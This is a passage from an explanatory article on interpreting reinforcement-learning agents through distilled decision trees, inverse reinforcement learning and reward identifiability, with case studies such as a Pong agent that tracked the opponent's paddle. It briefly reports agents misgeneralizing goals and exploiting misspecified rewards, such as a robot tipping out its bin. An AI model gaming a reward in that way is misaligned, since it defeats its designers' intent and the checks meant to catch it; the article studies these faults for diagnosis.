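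They trained the agent for 200,000 steps with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The reward function favoured survival and spare line capacity, and penalised overloads, illegal actions and system failure. For distillation, they kept only stressed states, in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. They sampled three actions from the agent's probabilities in each state, so the same state could appear in the records with different actions. They then fitted a tree with 100 leaves and a random forest of 100 trees.

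The tree chose the agent's most probable action in 78.3% of test states and one of the three top-ranked actions in 99.9%. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because two actions dominated the agent's behaviour in stressed states. The largest leaf near the top of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always returns the more common of those two actions.

Dmitruka and Freivalds then ran each policy on 100 new episodes of up to three weeks of simulated time.

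| Policy | Mean reward | Mean steps survived (of 6,048) | Episodes that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,821 | 1,584 | 3 |
| Agent | 4,530 | 3,884 | 37 |
| Tree | 5,584 | 4,728 | 59 |
| Random forest | 5,581 | 4,728 | 59 |

The tree earned 23% more than the agent it was copying, which is a reason for caution when using it for diagnosis, as it was with Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander tree. It kept the grid running to the end in 22 more episodes than the agent did, so the tree may lack a weakness that causes those failures in the agent.

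The agent and the tree also differed in permutation importance. The agent depended mainly on line loading, and its most important feature was the load on line 11. The tree depended mainly on bus topology, meaning which equipment was on which busbar, and its most important feature was the busbar assignment of one element. Impurity-based importance gave a similar result for the tree, with 14 topology features and only two line-loading features in the top 20.

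Line loading is close to what the reward function measures, whereas topology is something the agent can change to keep loads down. Someone who read only the tree might conclude that the agent had learned to prefer certain switch settings and paid little attention to overloads. They might then add a stronger overload penalty to correct a fault that the agent didn't have.

Dmitruka and Freivalds offer three explanations for the tree's higher reward. First, the agent's training had not fully converged, so it still picked inferior actions at random, while the tree always takes the same action in a given state. Second, the tree spent all its capacity on stressed states, where decisions matter. Third, trees handle on-off features such as busbar assignments well, and these may contain a simpler signal than the loads do. An easy way to check the first explanation would be to run the agent with its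 most probable action every time. If it then scored about as well as the tree, the tree's extra reward would come from removing the randomness and would be less of a worry.

The difference in importance is harder to interpret. Changing the topology alters power flow, so the two groups of features are physically linked, and shuffling one creates states that no real grid could be in. Some of the difference may reflect how a network and a tree extrapolate to such states. The sampling may also have contributed. Every record came from a state with a heavily loaded line, so a test for whether any line was above 85% could not have separated the records.

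Dmitruka and Freivalds say the tree's reliance on topology isn't necessarily a flaw, since operators also think about switching in terms of topology. But they warn that its rules may fail when the same topology occurs under different electrical conditions. In one episode, the tree briefly loaded a line to more than 120% of its limit. They tested the tree on one small grid and recommend separate safety checks before anyone uses such a tree.

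### ReShap: agreement, return and a human study

The comparison in *ReShap* covers more agents. Qian and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms on Ms. Pac-Man, RoadRunner and LunarLander. They recorded 1,000 episodes from each Ms. Pac-Man agent and distilled each policy into a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability for each action).

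The surrogate with higher action fidelity sometimes earned the lower return. For one LunarLander agent, the tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return, while the logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the agent's return. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary, which makes sense for choosing a controller, but neither model is a good basis for diagnosis.

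A surrogate can also agree perfectly with its agent without using any features. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so its tree is a single leaf that always predicts that action. The agent's SHAP scores were close to zero, so in this case at least, the agent was like its tree in making little use of the features.

Linear regression did badly for a different reason. It predicts the action's number and rounds the result, even though actions with nearby numbers need not be similar. On RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, its return fell to almost zero.

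In the human study, 50 participants saw Ms. Pac-Man states with a decision tree and answered four questions about which action the tree would choose. They then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues conclude that the method preserves comprehension and trust, but they present the answers only as charts and give no accuracy rate. The questions are also puzzling because they give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, while the worked path through the same tree tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds of about 20 or less.

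Even a clear success would have shown only that people can apply the tree's rules, because a participant could answer all four questions correctly about a tree that uses none of the features the agent relies on.

### Summaries written by language models

Since paths can be tedious to read, some researchers have a large language model put them into ordinary prose. *ReShap* instructs the model to trace the path and then translate it into a reason that fits the game. This can lead the model to add a purpose that is not in the path. In the published Ms. Pac-Man example, the model mostly repeated the thresholds, perhaps because the name "feature 13" does not indicate what the feature represents.

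Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested a case where the features do have meanings. In their simulated rescue mission, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They wrote the agents' policies by hand, so they knew the correct explanation for each action. Under the "rescue" policy, the agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, while under "search" they explored every room first. The most revealing states were ambiguous ones, in which both policies choose the same action now but different actions at the next step.

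For agents that followed "search", GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90% of 20 ambiguous states when it received the path from a distilled tree. It got none right when it received examples of the agent's behaviour instead, or only the current situation, because it assumed from the task description that the agents were there to rescue people. For agents that did follow "rescue", the same assumption made it right 70% of the time without any information about their behaviour.

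This is a serious problem for diagnosing rewards. A task description usually states the intended goal, so a language model that fills gaps from the description will tend to report that the agent pursues that goal, and will most likely be wrong about agents that have learned something else. The path reduced the problem, but even with it, the summaries named the agent's particular goal correctly only 35% of the time in the same ambiguous "search" states.

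People may not catch such errors. In a study with 29 participants, Zhang and colleagues found that summaries based on paths helped people predict an agent's next action about as well as explanations by a human expert. But the participants could not reliably tell which summaries contained false statements. They also showed no significant preference for the path-based summaries over those based on examples of behaviour. In interviews, some said they had liked an explanation even though they noticed it didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of another agent.

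Zhang and colleagues could check the summaries of the hand-written policies against the policies themselves. The same check isn't possible for a trained network, whose decision rules are unknown, so a summary that describes the tree accurately can still be wrong about the agent. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees that an explanation reflects how the agent really decides.

### Checks on the agent itself

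The most direct check is to change a feature and see whether the agent's action changes. For the robot, this would mean switching the light off while the charge is low, switching it on while the charge is full, and querying the network each time. A few dozen such states would show which feature the network relies on, which 10,000 ordinary states could not. Delfosse and colleagues intervened in this way when they hid the opponent's paddle from a Pong agent.

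An altered state used to compare the tree with the agent has to be physically possible. A bulb can fail without the battery changing, but the load on a power line can't change without something else changing too. In a simulator, one could hold the topology fixed, vary the demand for electricity, and compare the agent's response with the tree's. If the agent changed its action as the loads rose and the tree did not, the tree would be missing something the agent uses.

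A second check is to compute feature importance for the agent and the surrogate by the same method on the same states. Dmitruka and Freivalds discovered the mismatch in their study only because they did this. It helps to shuffle closely related features together first. Shuffling the robot's light and charge as a pair would show that the agent responds to at least one of them, and interventions could then separate their effects. Agreement between the scores is weaker evidence than disagreement, since both models might extrapolate in similar ways.

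Refitting the surrogate on new samples takes little compute and needs no changes to the environment. If some of the refitted trees split first on the charge and others on the light, the records don't determine which feature the agent uses, and neither tree is a reliable guide to it. Refitting tests only the surrogate. Retraining the agent may change what the agent itself relies on.

A tree that stays the same across samples could still be wrong, because every sample may share the same bias. New records from the power-grid agent would give the tree no information about calm states if they passed through the same 85% filter. For the robot, the useful states to add are those where the light does not match the charge, and someone may have to create them deliberately.

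## What an agent's behaviour can reveal about its reward

Suppose a surrogate picks the same action as the agent in every state and has complete feature fidelity. A reader then knows what the agent does and which features its choices depend on, but could still infer the wrong reward function from this.

The designer knows the reward function they wrote, but not what the agent learned to pursue. The usual way to describe what it learned is with another reward function, one under which the agent's behaviour would make sense. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers such a function from behaviour. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* traces the method to Ng and Russell, who in 2000 gave two motives for it: to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function for training a capable agent. A reward function that produces good behaviour is enough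 for training, but a designer diagnosing a fault also needs to know which features earn the reward.

### Two reward functions with the same best policy

In this example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It can step left or right, but a step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. The episode ends when it enters cell 4. The reward function, R₁, gives +1 for entering cell 4 and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to go right in every cell.

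*Potential shaping* changes a reward function without changing its best policies. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with Φ = 0 where the episode ends. The reward for a step from s to s′ then becomes

R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ(s) be 0.2 × s in cells 0 to 3 and 0 in cell 4. The reward for moving from cell 1 to cell 2, for example, is now 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16.

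| From cell | Right, R₁ | Right, R₂ | Left, R₁ | Left, R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.24 |

R₁ appears to reward reaching the end, while R₂ appears to reward progress and penalise turning back. The best policy under both is to always go right. R₂ adds a cell's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so over a whole episode only the subtraction of the starting cell's potential remains. From cell 2, going right is worth 0.9 under R₁ and 0.5 under R₂, while stepping left first and then going right is worth 0.729 and 0.329. Both values are lower under R₂ by 0.4, the potential of cell 2, so going right is still better by 0.171.

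A tree with a single leaf, "right", is a perfect surrogate for either agent. It does not split on position, although both reward functions depend on position and R₂ depends on it at nearly every step. Permutation importance, applied to the agent itself, would also give position a score of zero.

### How much a policy leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out exactly which reward functions cannot be told apart by observing a given kind of behaviour. They treat a policy, a Q-function or anything else computed from a reward function as an output, and they group together all reward functions that give the same output. They call this grouping the *invariance partition*. Reward functions are partially identifiable in the sense that even someone with perfect, unlimited observations of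 the output can find only the right group, not which reward function in it produced the output.

Potential shaping is one way to move within a group. Another is what Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, which changes the reward for each possible outcome of an action but keeps the average the same. When the can-collecting robot searches on low charge, it is equally likely to find two cans, for a reward of +2, or run its battery flat, for −3, so the average is −0.5. A second reward function that gives −11 for the successful search and +10 for the flat battery has the same average. It rewards the outcome the designer wanted to prevent, yet the robot's Q-values and best policy are the same under both functions.

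How large the group is depends on what someone observes.

| What someone observes | Changes to the reward function that remain undetectable |
|---|---|
| The Q-function | Redistribution over next states |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| A maximum-entropy policy | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same set of optimal actions in each state |

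A *Boltzmann-rational* agent makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × A), where A is the action's advantage under the best policy and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. A *maximum-entropy* agent maximises its return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, which produces a similar pattern. The results for both agents assume that the observer knows β.

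Such mistakes are informative. Suppose a third reward function for the corridor pays +1 for every step right and −1 for every step left, including a step into the wall. An optimal agent always goes right under this function, as it does under R₁, but a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10 behaves differently under the two. Under R₁, it goes right 67% of the time in cell 0 and 87% in cell 3, because a wasted step reduces the return more when the prize is close. Under the third reward function, it goes right almost always in cell 0 and 95% of the time in cell 3. An observer could therefore tell these two reward functions apart by where the agent makes the most mistakes, but could not distinguish R₁ from R₂, because shaping leaves every advantage unchanged.

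If the observer doesn't know β, more reward functions fit the agent's behaviour. A reward of −1 for every step is the same as multiplying R₁ by 9 and then shaping it with a potential of 10 in cells 0 to 3. An agent with this reward and β = 10/9 makes the same mistakes, equally often, as an agent with R₁ and β = 10. The observer therefore can't tell from behaviour whether the agent is rewarded for reaching the end or penalised for every step.

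The last row of the table leaves the most open. To build a reward function with the same optimal actions, choose any number Ψ(s) for each state as its new value. Then set the rewards so that

average of R₂ + γΨ(s′) = Ψ(s) for the optimal actions, and less than Ψ(s) for all others.

If Ψ is 5, 1, 7, 2 and 0 in cells 0 to 4, the rewards for stepping right from cells 0 to 3 are 4.1, −5.3, 5.2 and 2. As long as the rewards for stepping left are low enough, the agent still goes right from cell 1 despite the reward of −5.3, so nobody would guess these numbers from watching it.

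Even this result assumes that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. If it might always choose the same one of several equally good actions, a reward function that is zero everywhere also fits its behaviour, because every policy is optimal under that function. Recorded runs reveal even less. They can't constrain the reward for steps that the agent could never take, and an optimal agent's runs provide little information about states that it could reach but avoids.

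Economists studying how people make repeated choices arrived at similar results earlier. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) presents a theorem from Magnac and Thesmar (2002), which Cao et al. (2021) restated for maximum-entropy agents. Under this theorem, two reward functions that depend only on the state and action produce the same maximum-entropy policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Kang explains that an agent's choices show which actions look better than others in the same state, but not how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from what follows.

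Recent work has extended the theorem without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for continuous states and actions, such as a robot's joint angles. The reward is still fixed only up to potential shaping and changes on steps that the agent never takes. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) identifies a particularly simple member of the group. If an agent takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), then the reward function log π(a | s) explains its behaviour perfectly. Under this reward function, the agent goes right because going right is rewarded. Taking the logarithm of a surrogate's output probabilities therefore gives a reward function that fits the agent, but it tells the reader nothing new about the agent's purpose.

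### What the surrogate inherits

Skalse and colleagues also show that an object computed from another is at least as ambiguous about the reward function as the original. A surrogate tree fitted only to an agent's choices is computed from the policy and from details that don't depend on the reward, such as the size limit and the random sample. So the tree cannot distinguish reward functions that the policy doesn't distinguish, however well it is fitted.

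A surrogate often carries less information than the policy does. Most of the trees described earlier return a single action per leaf. Under R₁ with β = 10, the most common action is "right" in every cell, and the same holds for the third reward function. Both agents therefore yield the same one-leaf tree, which omits the action frequencies that could have told them apart. A tree that split on position and reported action probabilities in each leaf would keep those frequencies.

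VIPER is a partial exception, because its weights come from the Q-function. Under R₁, its weights for cells 0 to 3 are about 0.07, 0.15, 0.17 and 0.19. Under the reward for steps right, they are 1.34, 0.61, 0.46 and 0.29. If a tree is too small to copy the whole policy, these weights affect which states it copies best, so the tree can reveal something about the reward that the policy alone would not. But R₁ and R₂ give identical weights, because potential shaping lowers a state's value and all its Q-values by the same amount. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the tree either, because the weights keep their proportions.

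A reader with access to the Q-values can learn more about the reward from them directly than from a tree fitted with their help. In the corridor, each step has one outcome, so the reward for a step is its Q-value minus γ times the value of the next cell. For a step right from cell 2, this gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 under R₁ and 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.14 under R₂, which are the correct rewards. However, the calculation depends on accurate Q-values, and a trained agent has only estimates.

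### The locked door

Now lock cell 4 and put the key in cell 0. The agent picks up the key by entering cell 0, and without it a step right from cell 3 leads nowhere. The state consists of the agent's position and whether it has the key. The reward is still +1 for entering cell 4. The best policy is

```
if has_key: right
else: left
```

The surrogate's only split is on the key, which is not part of the reward function. It does not split on position, which determines when the reward arrives. Although the surrogate is exact, someone who read its splits as a list of what earns reward would be wrong about both the key and position.

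The key is an instrumental feature, like the can-collecting robot's battery charge. Conversely, a feature that earns reward may be missing from the rules if the agent should do the same thing whatever the feature's value. A designer who checks a tree for forbidden features, such as a customer's postcode, might therefore find none and wrongly conclude that the reward does not depend on them.

The rules also don't show whether a feature is rewarded in its own right or is only instrumental. Adding a bonus of 0.5 for picking up the key changes the reward but leaves the best policy and the tree the same. A designer who knows how the door works can see that the key would be useful without a bonus, so the behaviour can be explained without one, but the reward may still include it.

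A surrogate can still expose a fault in behaviour. If the tree had the rule "if has_key: stay", a designer would see at once that the agent never opens the door. It is harder to identify which part of the reward function caused the fault.

### Agents that learned badly

So far, every agent has been optimal or has made mistakes in a known pattern. Real training often stops early or covers some states poorly. Suppose that the original corridor has no lock, but that the agent almost never started in cell 0 during training and never learned what to do there. Its tree might be

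```
if position < 1: left
else: right
```

In cell 0, the agent walks into the wall for ever. Someone who assumed that the agent was optimal could explain this by a reward of 0.08 for each step into the wall. Staying in cell 0 would then be worth 0.8, more than the 0.729 for walking to cell 4. From cell 1, going back to the wall would be worth only 0.72, less than the 0.81 for going on. The tree would be exactly optimal under this reward, and the designer would be looking for a wall-hitting bonus that isn't in the actual reward function.

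*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. The paper is about inferring what people want, but its argument applies to any policy. It describes an agent as a reward function paired with a *planner*, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

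For any policy and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects them, since one can always define a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs that policy. The agent in the original corridor that always goes right might therefore be

- a competent planner with a reward for reaching cell 4;
- a planner that looks only one step ahead, with a reward of 1 for each step right;
- a planner that always picks the worst action, with a penalty for reaching cell 4;
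- a planner that goes right regardless, with no reward at all.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not help to identify its reward. Each explanation pairs a reward function with a planner, and they measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Absurd pairs are among the simplest because they need little beyond the policy itself. A sensible pair also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the reward function is negated and a second minus sign in the planner cancels the first. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair is very short, and they concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot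 come from observation alone.

For a trained agent, some of these assumptions are easy to defend. The designer knows that the training algorithm pushes towards higher returns, so the agent is very unlikely to be a planner that seeks the worst action. The designer can also run the agent from cell 0 and count its reward under the function they wrote. The agent gets 0 when it could have got 0.729, so maximising that function does not explain its behaviour. Either the agent learned to pursue something else or it learned nothing useful about cell 0, and the tree has the same rule in both cases.

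### Inference with stated assumptions

Inverse reinforcement learning relies on added assumptions to choose one reward function from those that fit the agent's behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning algorithms as different principles for making this choice. The choice may be reasonable, but it is determined by the algorithm rather than by the agent's behaviour.

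Kang explains a standard assumption in economics, the *anchor action*. In each state, the analyst declares that the reward of one action is known, usually zero. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, that action was replacing the engine, whose cost the analyst put into the model. For a maximum-entropy agent with known γ and known effects of each action, the rest follows in three steps:

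1. Compare how often the agent takes each action with how often it takes the anchor action. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between their Q-values.
2. Use the known reward of the anchor action to work out the value of every state.
3. Subtract the discounted value of what comes next from each Q-value. What remains is the reward.

Suppose the analyst assumes that a step left in the corridor has a reward of 0. This excludes R₂, in which steps left from cells 1 to 3 have rewards between −0.24 and −0.20, and selects R₁. The method would return R₁ even if the agent had trained on R₂. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it does not restrict which choices the model can represent. In diagnosis, however, the anchor determines which steps seem to earn reward, which is what the designer wanted to learn.

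Other methods restrict the form of the reward function. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from those of an imitator, and builds the classifier's score from a reward part and a potential part, which are meant to separate during training. According to Kang, they do so only if the reward depends on the state alone, each action has a single certain outcome, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches an exact balance. Otherwise, the shaping ambiguity returns. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with rewards that may change over time, which adds ambiguity at every step. It narrows the candidates by assuming that the reward has a sparse or low-rank structure, and reports more interpretable and transferable rewards in several grid worlds.

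The assumptions about behaviour matter as much as those about the reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats it as well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. Its sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines how much this affects the inferred reward. It proves that, for a small enough error margin, an algorithm that assumes an optimal agent is not guaranteed to infer a reward function within that margin if the agent behaves according to any other model. The only exception is the trivial case of one state and two actions.

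Stating the assumptions is still useful, because others can then dispute them. Someone who glances at a tree and says the agent "wants the key" also makes assumptions about optimality and the form of the reward, but without stating them.

### Watching the agent in several environments

Changing the environment can expose a flaw in a reward function, because one that works in one environment may fail in another. Suppose cell 4 is unlocked, the key is still in cell 0, and the agent starts in cell 2. If only cell 4 earns reward, walking straight there is worth 0.9 and fetching the key first is worth 0.59. With a bonus of 0.5 for the key, the detour is worth 1.04. Agents trained on these two rewards had identical trees when the door was locked, but now they go in opposite directions.

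The robot's redistributed reward also stops agreeing with the original when the environment changes. Suppose a new battery reduces the risk of running flat on a low-charge search from 50% to 10%. Under the original reward function, such a search now has an average reward of 1.5 and becomes better than recharging. Under the version with −11 and +10, its average reward is −8.9, so the robot should still recharge. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes change at all, a reward function that fitted perfectly before can give that action any average reward in the new environment. This result requires a reward that can vary with the next state, since redistribution is impossible when the reward depends only on the state and action.

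Potential shaping is different because the formula for R₂ preserves the best policies in every environment. No change of environment will therefore separate R₂ from R₁, and predicting an optimal agent's behaviour doesn't require separating them. But many methods look for a reward that depends only on the state and action. These methods have to average over the next states of the original environment, and that average is no longer correct when the environment changes. Two sufficiently different environments can then resolve the ambiguity, as several research groups have shown since 2021.

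Whether environments differ enough to reveal a reward depends on which features can vary independently. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a single environment can reveal only the parts of a reward that correspond to differences between possible runs. In CoinRun's training levels, a run that reached the coin also reached the wall beside it. Observers could estimate the combined value of the coin and the wall, but not the value of each, however many runs they watched. Levels with the coin elsewhere make it possible to separate the two values.

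Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the environments. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment where a new demonstration would add most to what the earlier ones established. In one experiment, it chose from 100 small mazes with the same three goals. A version that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that took 100 when cycling through the mazes. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert moved at random there, which showed that all the cells it could reach were worth the same.

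After 100 demonstrations in randomly generated environments, they also tested the inferred rewards in 1,000 environments that the method had not seen. The figures are the largest loss of return in any of these 1,000 environments, for two kinds of training set.

| Method | Evenly varied environments | Unevenly varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing environments, no first phase | 0.029 | 0.126 |
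| Cycling through environments | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Inferring a reward from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Inferring a reward from demonstrations in a single environment did worse than copying the expert's policy. The usual argument for inferring a reward is that it should carry over to new situations better than a copied policy, but here it did so only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

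The environments were small, with at most 49 states, and the method was given the expert's level of randomness. If that information is wrong, an error remains that grows with the expert's distance from optimal behaviour. Villin and colleagues also prove that some error is unavoidable when a new environment depends on parts of the reward that no available environment reveals. Adding environments does not resolve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised either, because a planner can be wrong in every environment.

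A more basic obstacle to inspecting a trained network this way is that the theorems assume an expert that adapts to each environment and acts well in it, whereas a trained network keeps the policy it has. If the designer moves the key-fetching agent to the corridor with the unlocked door, it will follow its tree and fetch the key whether or not there was ever a bonus, because its state doesn't include the lock. The agent in the experiment by Langosco and colleagues collected surplus keys in the same way. To get behaviour suited to the new environment, the designer would have to retrain the network, and would then be studying a new agent. Moving a fixed network to new situations is a good test for goal misgeneralization, but the results don't satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

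### Testing whether the behaviour is acceptable

A designer may be able to check an agent's behaviour without knowing its reward function. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proposes a short set of questions, like a driving test, that an agent passes only if its behaviour is good enough by a person's standard. It defines an agent as ε-aligned if, under the person's reward function, its policy's return from every state is at most ε below the best possible return.

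This avoids much of the ambiguity. In the original corridor, an agent that always goes right is perfectly aligned with the aim of reaching cell 4, whether R₁, R₂ or a penalty per step produced it. The badly trained agent loses nothing when it starts in cells 1 to 3 but loses 0.729 when it starts in cell 0, so it fails for any ε below 0.729.

Brown and colleagues prove that short tests can be exact under two conditions. The agent must be *rational*, meaning that it maximises some reward function, and that function must be a weighted sum of features that the person also uses. In one of their examples, a grid world gives a reward of 50 for the green goal, −1 for each white cell and −50 for each blue water cell. Two questions are enough for an exact test here: whether the agent prefers going to the goal over visiting more white cells, and whether it prefers white cells to water.

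Many agents can't answer questions about preferences, so a tester can only show them a state and ask for an action. An exact test is impossible for these agents, because one that gives the right answer once might act differently the next time. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of picking the states. Asking wherever a wrong action would lose a lot of reward produced many redundant questions. Choosing states along a few especially informative routes took fewer questions and was nearly always accurate. Asking only about states that ruled out some reward function no other state ruled out gave the shortest tests, but let more misaligned agents pass.

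A decision tree that matched the agent perfectly would let a tester check its behaviour without sampling. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, the tree covers every state in a limited number of leaves, and the tester can look for a bad action in each leaf. With an imperfect tree, the tester would again be unsure how the agent acts in some states.

In a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues built the test from a person's preferences between pairs of routes, so nobody had to write down a reward function. With simulated preferences, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. People's answers are less consistent than simulated ones, and people may judge routes by features that the test doesn't include.

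The tester has to judge the agent's behaviour against the intended goal. If the tester reuses the reward function that trained the agent, a misspecified reward will go unnoticed. For example, the can-collecting robot that tips out its bin would get a perfect score.

Passing a test in one environment is also weak evidence about how an agent will behave in others. Brown and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to check a rational agent in every environment with the same states and reward function, even if the actions and their effects differ. Identifying the reward function to a given precision takes a number of environments that grows with the number of states. Their tester, however, can build any environment and see the agent's complete optimal policy in both, which nobody can do with a network whose training has ended.

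## Game agents whose rules exposed a wrong objective

Changing an agent's surroundings is a good way to test a suspicion about what it learned. Researchers have done this with agents in a few Atari games and a small grid world. They read the rules of an agent or its surrogate, found something that didn't fit the intended goal, and attempted a repair. The cases differ in where the fault lay and in how much the rules helped find it.

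### SCoBots: agents built for inspection

Delfosse and colleagues designed their agents, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), so that a person can check every stage between the screen and the action:

1. An object detector turns the latest frames into a list of objects with their positions, sizes, colours and so on.
2. Functions written by people compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them.
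3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these features.
4. VIPER distils the network into a decision tree, which then plays the game.

Unlike the tree Bastani and colleagues fitted for Pong, this one receives the same named features as the network, so it can refer to anything the network could use.

A person can guide a SCoBot in two ways. One is *pruning*, which removes objects, relations or actions before training. The other is an extra reward built from the relations:

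extra reward = Σ α_g × g

Here g is the value of a relation and α_g is a weight that the person chooses. For example, if the weight on the vertical distance between paddle and ball is −1, an agent whose paddle is 12 pixels too high loses 12 points of reward at that step.

Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games, with three training runs for each kind of agent. They compared SCoBots with standard networks that take the screen image as input ("pixel agents"). The table gives average scores for the three games in which guidance had a specific fault to correct.

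| Game | Random play | Human | Pixel agent | Unguided SCoBot | Guided SCoBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,336 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |

SCoBots reportedly do at least as well as pixel agents on all nine games. The guided SCoBot scored lower in Boxing, with 69 against 90, but the human score there is only 4.3.

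### Pong: watching the opponent instead of the ball

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The agent controls one paddle and a fixed routine controls the other. Nothing seemed wrong with the unguided SCoBot from the scores alone.

In the state that Delfosse and colleagues examined, however, the action chosen by the agent's tree depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the ball's position hardly mattered. This led them to look at how the opponent moves. The opponent follows the ball's height with a slight delay, so an agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle is also roughly in line with the ball. They let a random player play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the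 paddle the more dependable guide.

The importance maps had shown no sign of this. For the pixel agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player. The maps were equally consistent with an agent that tracks the ball and watches the opponent and with one that uses the opponent to locate the ball.

To check the diagnosis, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The scores of both SCoBots and pixel agents fell to the level of random play. Agents trained with DQN, an older algorithm, failed similarly. Networks that had not been distilled had the same fault, so distillation did not introduce it into the tree.

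Hiding the opponent's paddle is a crude test because no agent had ever seen Pong with one paddle, and a network might fail in such a strange situation whatever it normally relies on. A second variation, *LazyEnemy*, avoids this problem. The opponent stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball, so its height no longer tracks the ball while the ball travels to the agent. Nothing else changes, and both paddles are in positions that could occur in an ordinary game. Agents did badly in this version as well.

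To repair the agent, Delfosse and colleagues pruned the opponent from its inputs and trained again. The new SCoBot scored 17.5, against 17.2 before. It could also play with the opponent hidden, as expected, since an agent that never receives the opponent's position gets the same inputs whether or not the opponent is visible. The score is more informative, because it shows that an agent can learn to win without that position. According to the researchers, it wins with steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching.

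They also found a repair by accident. A Pong player that moves at random wins a point only about every 2,230 steps. To speed up learning, they added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, which cut this to about 820 steps. The resulting agents didn't rely on the opponent either, even though they could still see it.

The fault in Pong lay in what the agent had learned. The reward function rewards winning points, which is what the designer wants, and it would have rewarded an agent that watched the ball just as well. It is less clear whether this counts as goal misgeneralization. The agent relied on the opponent's paddle, whose position matched the ball's in training but not elsewhere, which fits the definition. But when the paddle disappears, the agent's play drops to random. The CoinRun agent was skilfully pursuing another goal when it ran past the coin, whereas the Pong agent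 has lost its means of finding the ball, which looks more like incompetence.

Pong is also the clearest case of rules revealing a fault. Delfosse and colleagues say nobody had known about the fault, although Pong is among the most familiar tests in the field. They noticed the opponent's routine only because of the tree.

### Replacing one word in a program

Kohler and colleagues already knew about this fault when they distilled their own Pong agent with INTERPRETER. Their program is short enough to print in full, and the opponent appears in only one of its six tests:

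```
if ball_x <= 0.05:
    if enemy_y <= 0.25: down
    else: up
```

They replaced `enemy_y` with `ball_y` and kept the threshold unchanged. The edited program did as well as before in ordinary Pong and no longer lost points in LazyEnemy. The edit required no retraining, whereas pruning a SCoBot means training a new network.

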